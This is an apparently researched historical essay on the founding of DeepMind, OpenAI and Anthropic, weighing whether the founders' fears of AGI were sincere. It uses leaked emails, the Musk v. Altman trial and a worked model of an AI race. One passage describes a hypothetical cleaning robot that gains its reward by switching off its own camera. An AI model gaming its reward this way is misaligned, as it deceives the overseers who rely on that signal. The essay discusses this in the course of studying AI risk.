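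Hassabis had another ambition, closer to Legg's reasoning. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on LessWrong points out that he identifies both with the pure scientist and with Ender Wiggin, the boy in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game* who commands humanity's defence against aliens. The reviewer sees a tension between the two goals and asks whether Hassabis can achieve both or is dividing his effort, which Mallaby leaves open. A pure scientist can be content for somebody else to make the discovery, but someone who sees himself as Ender needs to be in charge at the decisive moment and will find it easy to believe that AGI is safer in his hands.

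Hassabis made most of these remarks long after the event, as a Nobel laureate whose company belonged to Google, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 2010. By January 2015 he certainly took the risk seriously enough to help organise the Puerto Rico conference. Suleyman was also on the organising committee, but his earlier views are harder to establish. According to tianpan.co (2026), a summary of Mallaby's book, he joined DeepMind after a pitch at a poker game, which does not suggest that fear of extinction drew him in. Legg was demonstrably afraid of AI, but Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17, so it would be wrong to say that the founders started DeepMind out of fear.

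### The sale to Google

DeepMind's investors had been losing patience before Google bought the company in January 2014. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel was cooler towards DeepMind by late 2012. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund pulled out of leading the third funding round at the last minute, though it still contributed. By Mallaby's account, Google paid $650 million for DeepMind. He estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years, far more than any venture capitalist was offering.

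The founders made safety a formal condition of the sale, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of another interview with the biographer. Demanding limits on what Google could do with the company risked a lower price or no deal, so the condition is some evidence that the founders meant what they said about the danger. It could also have served their interests, since a board with authority over AGI would have given them a way to resist their new owner.

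On either reading, the board was not a publicity stunt. When someone asked Legg for a follow-up to his 2011 interview, including a question about the board, he replied that DeepMind was not doing any media. Google may have wanted silence after the purchase, but a company using fear of AI to advertise itself would hardly have turned down the interview.

The larger problem was control, because Legg's case for building AGI assumed that careful people would decide how to use it. But a team that wants to be first needs a great deal of money, and DeepMind got its money from an owner that had the final say. After January 2014, how much the founders could influence the use of their work depended partly on whether Google kept its promise. Google never published a list of the ethics board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015.

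## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2021

A lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made years of their private email public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages. The compiler later checked all of them against the originals, although a reader of the LessWrong version, *OpenAI Email Archives*, noticed one phrase that differs between the court's copy and OpenAI's.

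Private messages to colleagues are usually better evidence of people's beliefs than speeches are. But the parties to a lawsuit helped choose which of these emails became public. Private messages can also be written to persuade, especially when the recipient is a billionaire who might fund the project.

### Altman's warning and his plan

In February 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. That month, in a personal blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everyone.

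Altman restated Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument in everyday language and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his readers. He compared a machine that kills everyone to a person washing their hands, who wants the bacteria out of the way but wishes them no harm. He declined to say whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to admit the danger and then dismiss it as remote. He granted that evolution might lead to machines succeeding humanity, which Moravec had welcomed, but as a human he felt that people should fight it.

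In a second post a few days later, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI (the renamed Singularity Institute) and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic. Altman had taken the argument from a book by an Oxford philosopher and shown drafts of his version to people who had been debating it for years. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies invented the extinction story.

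On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible "to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up-style pay if the project worked.

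Shane Legg had reasoned in much the same way before he helped found DeepMind, but he wanted to get ahead of builders who ignored safety, while Altman wanted to get ahead of Google. Google already owned DeepMind, whose founders had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference on AI safety four months before Altman's email. Musk has since said that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough, but Altman did not give this as a reason in the email.

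In June 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that the lab should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because spreading power among many people seemed safest. In the same message, he proposed that when the good of the world was not obvious, five people should decide how to use the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither man noted that giving five rich technologists control of the first AGI would also concentrate power.

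Altman had also been preparing a public letter in favour of regulation. He advised holding it back until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message that starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. In fact he had called for regulation months before. He was planning when to publish a safety message, and how to explain it, with the new organisation's interests in mind. The email contains no sign that he wanted rules that would hurt rivals, and in May he had written that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

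People who give the historical reply often cite Altman's February post because it came ten months before OpenAI, but his own recollection makes it less useful to them. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports him saying that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he "wanted to start an AGI effort". If he has the year right, he wanted to build AGI before he published his warning about it. He was speaking a decade later, when it was flattering to have been early, so the date is uncertain. Even so, the post is better evidence that he feared AGI before OpenAI existed than that he feared it before he wanted to build it.

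### The launch

OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". They exchanged drafts of the opening, in which they promised to benefit humanity without any obligation to make money. Altman's draft called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and not something "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published announcement included a sentence on how badly human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly, but did not mention extinction.

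Altman and Musk had both warned in public that AI could cause human extinction, so OpenAI's founders could have used that fear to advertise the new organization if they had thought it would help. But they needed AI researchers, many of whom found such talk foolish, and Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted messaging that would appeal to the research community.

The project's moral appeal saved OpenAI money. The first offer letters gave a salary of $175,000, while Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of the recruits about $1.25 million a year. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers". He proposed large raises, and an hour later reported that the staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. The recruits gave up a lot of money, which suggests that many of them believed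 in the mission.

The founders' public and private accounts differed in other ways:

- Brockman hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. On launch day, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well, and that with the right people OpenAI would prevail.
- The announcement spoke of $1 billion in commitments. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI later put the nonprofit's total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.
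- The announcement presented freedom from financial obligations as a strength. In an email that OpenAI has since publicised, Musk had written three weeks earlier that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would "probably" be better.

### How open OpenAI meant to be

In the weeks after the launch, Musk and Altman defended the idea of giving AI away. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed one of their interviews in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The interviewer asked whether their technology would help a "Dr. Evil" who used it. Altman answered that many AIs were likely to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else" if it went wrong or a bad actor obtained it.

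Alexander objected that everyone was discussing who would "use" such an intelligence "as if it were a microwave". Altman had argued in February that the danger was a machine that nobody controls. Handing out copies of such a machine would help only if some of them kept acting in humanity's interest, and Altman had not explained why they would.

Someone sent Musk the post on 2 January 2016, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour with a summary of its argument. The post argued that if AI improves itself very quickly once it passes some point, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in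 the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

Critics often quote this exchange as proof of bad faith, and the remark about recruitment supports them. But it is also good evidence of fear, because Sutskever was discussing an intelligence explosion with three colleagues and treated it as a reason to change what the organisation did. The founders were less candid about using openness to attract staff, but they did not keep the plan to become less open entirely secret. In November 2015, Altman had proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying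 that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

Musk also feared a competitor, DeepMind. In February 2016, he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. In the same message, he urged Brockman to offer researchers more money.

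### The fight over control, 2017 and 2018

By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not pay for AGI. Sutskever explained why in June. Previously, a big cluster had let a company run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10- to 100-fold. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware, and that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

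Brockman outlined a path from a nonprofit, until the end of 2017, to a for-profit company from 2018 and eventually a government project, which he dated "??". Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. The dispute was over who would run the company. According to Brockman's messages, Musk wanted more than half of the shares. Musk wrote in September that he "would unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, until he had about a quarter of the votes.

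On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their own decisions.

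The "Honest Thoughts" email is probably the best evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed. Its two senders admitted things that made them look bad, and they risked losing their largest donor. Musk cut off the money that afternoon, saying he would otherwise be a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". The founders would be unlikely to have fought so hard over who would control AGI if they had thought it was a marketing story.

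But the fear in these messages is mostly about people. In 2015 Altman wrote about machines that destroy humanity because they are indifferent to it, while in 2017 the founders worried that one man would own the machine. A permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The fear of a dictatorship is also more convenient for someone who wants to build AGI, because he can respond by building it himself, whereas the fear that nobody can control AGI is a reason not to build it.

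The founders kept the nonprofit for the moment. Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between Musk and the others, reported that "Holden" disliked the move to a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. "Holden" was almost certainly Karnofsky, whose organisation, Open Philanthropy, had granted OpenAI $30 million that year.

In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that night comes closer than any other document in the archive to direct evidence for the instrument claim. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. To keep it, he proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit if possible, put more effort into safety and give the government policy advice, since officials often mistrusted recommendations from companies. He also wanted OpenAI to "be perceived" as providing a public good to researchers.

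Brockman was treating a reputation for caring about safety as an asset, including with the government. But he did not suggest exaggerating the danger, and he wanted OpenAI to earn the reputation with real work, unlike the "fig leaf" at other institutions. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a race to the finish. He was writing to a donor who cared about AI risk and was thinking of leaving, so he had a reason to stress both safety and the chance of winning. He was too optimistic in claiming that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years.

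Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March, Zilis told him that Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the original stake. OpenAI created its for-profit arm the following year.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business, with help from Microsoft. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported that Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that sour grapes motivated Musk and that he wanted to damage a competitor.

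On 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim late were not to decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. The verdict therefore does not settle what the founders' motives were or whether they betrayed the original mission.

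Musk said at once that he would appeal. The next day he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still before the same court. When Mondaq reviewed the case in August, the judge had appointed a mediator, on 1 July, but had not granted Musk's request, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Headlines that summer about an appeal by xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, refer to a different lawsuit, over trade secrets (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

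Altman testified under oath at the trial that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", which matches the emails of 2017. Under cross-examination about his honesty, he conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That explains why he might defend the company now, but it is little evidence of his motives in 2015, when he joined a nonprofit that had no shares to give him.

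Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and now runs it, shares the concern about extinction but gave one of the harshest judgments. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, he asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power", he said. The emails support a less sweeping conclusion. The founders feared what AGI might do, feared Google in particular, and each wanted a large part in building AGI. All of these were reasons to start a lab, so its founding cannot show which was strongest.

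### Amodei before Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, encountered the argument about AI risk ten years before he founded Anthropic. In 2011 he joined Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn in a conversation about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky was there as the institute's critic, and taking part doesn't prove that Amodei agreed with the institute, but it does mean that he knew the case for AI risk well at a time when knowing it could not help his career. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks only to 2016, so he is not exaggerating how early he started.

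Amodei moved into industry in 2014, when he joined Baidu and worked under Andrew Ng. Soon afterwards, Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei evidently did not adopt Ng's view, since he was helping Altman with the posts on superhuman machine intelligence at about the same time.

In June 2016, while at Google, Amodei and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways in which a machine can cause accidents:

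- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own camera.
- It has to learn which rubbish its owner would mind losing, though it can't ask about every item.
- It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

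The first two are versions of Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose, but researchers could now study them in small experiments with existing software. Amodei and his co-authors deliberately set aside superintelligence, writing that people could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, and that raising them could make the discussion too speculative. The paper made safety respectable in machine learning as the Puerto Rico letter had, by leaving out the most controversial claim. Because it left that claim out, the paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about safety but weak evidence that he feared extinction. The 2011 conversation and his help with Altman's posts are better evidence of that fear.

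Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to lead its research. He oversaw GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced much of the industry that larger models would keep getting better. He left at the end of that year with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. When it announced the departures, OpenAI wrote that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

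Observers often attribute the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he had nothing against making money from AI, but that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. No lawsuit has made public the Anthropic founders' correspondence from that period, so the evidence for why they left is mostly what they chose to say later.

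### The reason for building what it fears

Anthropic started in 2021 with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Its leaders have explained why a company that fears powerful AI should build it, most fully in "Core Views on AI Safety" in 2023. They argue that powerful AI is likely to arrive soon whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. In their view, some of the dangers will appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to work on such models, which are too expensive for a small charity or a university to train. They also argue that a company with one of the best models can set an example for its competitors and has more influence on policy.

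Altman made the first claim in his email of May 2015. The argument that safety research needs capable models resembles Legg's complaint that abstract work on the safety of unknown machines would be "very shaky". It had become more convincing by 2021, because language models had abilities that their designers did not predict, and researchers without access to a model could not test methods for controlling it.

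A company may not need to build the most powerful model in order to study powerful ones. A laboratory that stayed a year behind the leaders could study nearly everything that existed and put less pressure on them. Anthropic answers that influence and money go to the leading companies. This may be true, but an ambitious founder would also want to believe it. The argument makes commercial success part of the safety plan, so outsiders can seldom tell from a product launch whether the company is pursuing safety or commercial success.

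Amodei was discussing AI risk twelve years before Anthropic released Claude. This rules out the simplest version of the capture charge against the company, that he became concerned about AI because he was selling a chatbot.

### The labs compared

Some founders of major AI labs had no history of worrying about existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that the idea of AI as a huge danger "seems farfetched to me", according to a journalist's message in the email archive. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he didn't believe in God. Liang Wenfeng, who funded the Chinese lab DeepSeek out of his hedge fund, told the news site 36Kr in 2023 that his main reason was curiosity.

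| Lab | Founded | Founders' documented earlier concern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Legg wrote in 2008 that the first powerful AGI might kill people | Legg's comments on Yudkowsky's essay |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 2013 | None known; Zuckerberg later dismissed the danger | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015 | *Machine intelligence, part 1* |
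| Anthropic | 2021 | Amodei discussed the Singularity Institute in 2011 and wrote about AI accidents in 2016 | The 2011 conversation; "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk warned of AI in 2014 and wrote in 2016 that people should approach it with caution | *OpenAI Email Archives*; AP for the founding date |
| Mistral | 2023 | None known | Mensch's 2024 interview |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None known | Liang's 2023 interview |
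| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever discussed the danger of a sudden takeoff in January 2016 | *OpenAI Email Archives*; Dyos for the founding date |

The five labs with a record of early concern are closely connected, so they are not five separate cases of worried people deciding to build AI. Musk invested in DeepMind before he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who had helped to build OpenAI. The three labs without such a record build the same kind of system, so a founder does not need to fear AGI to pursue it.

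## Whether risk concern helped start the race

In 2011 Shane Legg, already working at DeepMind, worried that wider awareness of AI risk might set off an arms race. According to the race counter-charge, something like this then happened, and people who feared AGI helped to bring it closer. Set out as a chain of causes, the charge runs:

1. Writing about AI risk convinced some talented people, and some rich ones, that AGI was possible and would matter enormously.
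2. A few of them founded and funded DeepMind in 2010.
3. Fear of DeepMind, and of Google once it owned DeepMind, led others to found OpenAI in 2015.
4. A split over safety at OpenAI produced Anthropic in 2021.
5. The labs' releases made everyone else hurry.

This charge and the invention claim cannot both be true, because the labs cannot have made up the writing that led people to found them. A critic who accepts the chain must give up the invention claim but can keep the instrument claim.

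### Who makes the charge

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the claim that concern about AI risk helped start the race to build AGI. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money when few investors took the idea seriously, and being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The praise was not entirely friendly, since Yudkowsky thought that building AGI would probably kill everyone.

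Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but he credited Yudkowsky more than seven years later, and it suited him to say that his industry's fiercest critic had helped inspire it. His documents from 2015 show that the risk literature influenced him, since he was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* months before he proposed the lab. Nothing he wrote at the time shows that Yudkowsky in particular was decisive.

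Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI mattered, and regards it as a disaster. In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI by making the question who would own AGI. Online commenters say Yudkowsky has admitted that his own efforts helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, but in this thread he blames the people who launched OpenAI, not the people who had frightened them about AI.

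There is some evidence of the cooperation that was later lost. In January 2015 DeepMind's founders helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, where Musk and Yudkowsky both spoke. But the cooperation cannot have been very close if Altman was proposing a rival to Google four months later.

A third version comes from the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen. Alexander Berger described it in a 2021 interview, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million. According to Berger, Nielsen had tweeted that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had been "to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI", and to accelerate AI in general. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he complained that he had not seen the effective altruism movement grapple with the possibility.

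The claim, as Berger relayed it, has a problem with dates. Effective altruism took its name in 2011, the year after DeepMind began, so the movement cannot have caused DeepMind's founding unless it includes the older circle around the Singularity Institute. Nielsen's later essay makes a different argument, about technical research, which bears on the last link of the chain.

### From the warnings to DeepMind

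Legg is the best example of a founder whom the risk debate influenced, but he was already an AI theorist, and Demis Hassabis had long wanted to build powerful AI. OpenAI's first recruits were AI researchers too. Their willingness to accept lower pay suggests that the mission could draw researchers away from other employers. Such moves don't add talent to the field, but they can start a bidding war and lead people to work on AGI who would otherwise have worked on advertising or speech recognition.

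The evidence about funding is better. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's conference, and his firm became their first investor. Without that meeting, they might have found another investor or waited. By the end of 2012, neural networks had begun to win image recognition competitions, which would have made an AI company easier to fund. A reasonable guess is that the meeting got DeepMind funded a year or two sooner, and it might have decided whether the company existed at all.

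It is less clear that fear of AI led to DeepMind's funding, because the conference also attracted people who were thrilled by superintelligence, and Thiel seems to have been mostly one of them. The circle that warned about AI risk helped to fund the company, but partly because its members also wanted AGI.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

The third link is the best documented, since emails between OpenAI's founders show that they wanted to get ahead of Google and DeepMind. Hagey adds that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Thiel was therefore involved in funding the Singularity Institute and DeepMind, and in the origins of DeepMind's rival, OpenAI.

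In the emails, the founders mainly feared that the wrong people would control AGI, and a person can want to beat Google for that reason without believing that AI might kill everyone. But they thought control mattered so much because they expected AGI to be overwhelmingly powerful, an expectation they had taken largely from the literature on risk.

The fourth link is weaker than people who cite the chain usually assume. People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, but the evidence for why they left OpenAI is mostly what they chose to say later, and it does not prove that they left because of a dispute over safety.

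### The grant of 2017

Critics of Open Philanthropy argue that one of its decisions helped start the race. In March 2017, the foundation recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a much broader proposal to fund the whole organisation. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance.

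The foundation said openly that OpenAI was trying to build very powerful AI, and it counted this as a reason for the grant. It argued that if such AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the extra research the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment.

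The page also discloses that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people who judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" were therefore judging friends and family, though this does not show that the decision was wrong.

The obvious criticism is that a charity worried about AI gave money to a group whose goal was AGI. If the grant brought AGI closer, it left less time to prepare. At $10 million a year, the grant would have covered roughly a third of OpenAI's costs in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, which was about a quarter of its expenses.

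Defenders say critics overrate the effect of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* calls it a misunderstanding to think the grant helped bring OpenAI into existence. The commenter, who had gone back to messages from the period, describes Altman's attitude as being that he would love Open Philanthropy to join in, but "no worries if not". An anonymous recollection is weak evidence, but the dates support it, because OpenAI had been running for over a year when the grant came. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was also more than thirty times as large as the grant.

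If OpenAI did not need the money, as this defence holds, then the grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage, which was the point of making it. According to the reply, Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but the difference this made is hard to establish. A board seat did give worried outsiders a vote. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who joined that year, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and she lost her seat.

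Discussing the grant later with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not think this was the only consideration, and he credited OpenAI with some important precedents. The best argument against the grant may be about endorsement rather than money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy hoped that working with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable, but an endorsement can also make the lab more respectable to people who worry about safety.

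### From the labs to a race

*Timeline of AI safety* dates the "arms race" from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. This is good evidence that OpenAI changed when Google released a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it changed when Google could build one, since Google already had LaMDA.

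By late 2022, OpenAI was reacting to rivals as well as provoking them. On 1 October, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or anyone else did. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces part of the email, which became public in *Musk v. Altman*. Altman expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Somebody afraid of a race might also want fewer entrants, but Altman did not give that reason in the passage.

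Safety research may have sped up AI development more directly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began to develop in the mid-2010s to align AI systems. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers the program scores highly. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. Nielsen thinks its success helped to start a "furious race" to superintelligence. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

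Nielsen argues that the safety researchers supplied a part that the product needed, and this argument does not depend on who inspired whom. But any company that wanted customers would have looked for a way to make a polite chatbot. Nielsen describes alignment work as safety that the market supplies, because companies will pay for it. If so, the researchers probably affected when such a chatbot arrived more than whether one did.

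He also combines the race counter-charge with a version of the selection claim. He thinks AI companies spread the belief that alignment is the central problem by choosing arguments that suited them. In his view, these arguments "originated largely outside the market", notably in the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### A model of the race from 2013

Two years before OpenAI was founded, people who worried about AI risk had described how a race could make disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, so the idea came from the two organisations most closely associated with the warnings. *AI and Society* published a journal version in 2016.

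In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

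Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The paper's result for the leader's safety follows in a few steps:

1. The leader chooses safety *s*. A rival that is behind by Δ can overtake only if it chooses a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If the rival overtakes, its expected payoff is therefore just under *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the rival.
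4. Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
5. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/*e*, or up to 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than that, without tempting the rival to cut corners and overtake.

The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with safety just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A lead of 0.5 with enmity of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe.

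These are the best cases. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could also settle at a safety level of 0.3 and the rival at 0.1. Neither would gain by changing its level alone, and disaster would be 70 per cent likely.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less about each other. The percentages below come from their formulas and assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as precautions.

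| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. Risk is lowest when teams don't know how they compare. This surprised Armstrong and his colleagues, but a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. They recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. OpenAI's founders did nearly the opposite when they added a team, set it up against Google and at first planned to publish most of its work. Publishing may also help rivals catch up, which reduces Δ, the capability gap between the leading teams. In the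 model's terms, Yudkowsky's complaint about lost cooperation is that the launch increased both the number of teams and their enmity.

The model cannot show that this happened, or how large the effect was. Nobody has measured Δ or *e* for real companies, so the figures of 60 and 80 per cent illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whose mistake would cause a catastrophe. It treats every precaution as a delay, although a participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. Training ChatGPT to behave better, for example, also made it a better product. Armstrong and colleagues listed uncertain capabilities, differing levels of enmity between teams and gradual change over time as possible refinements.

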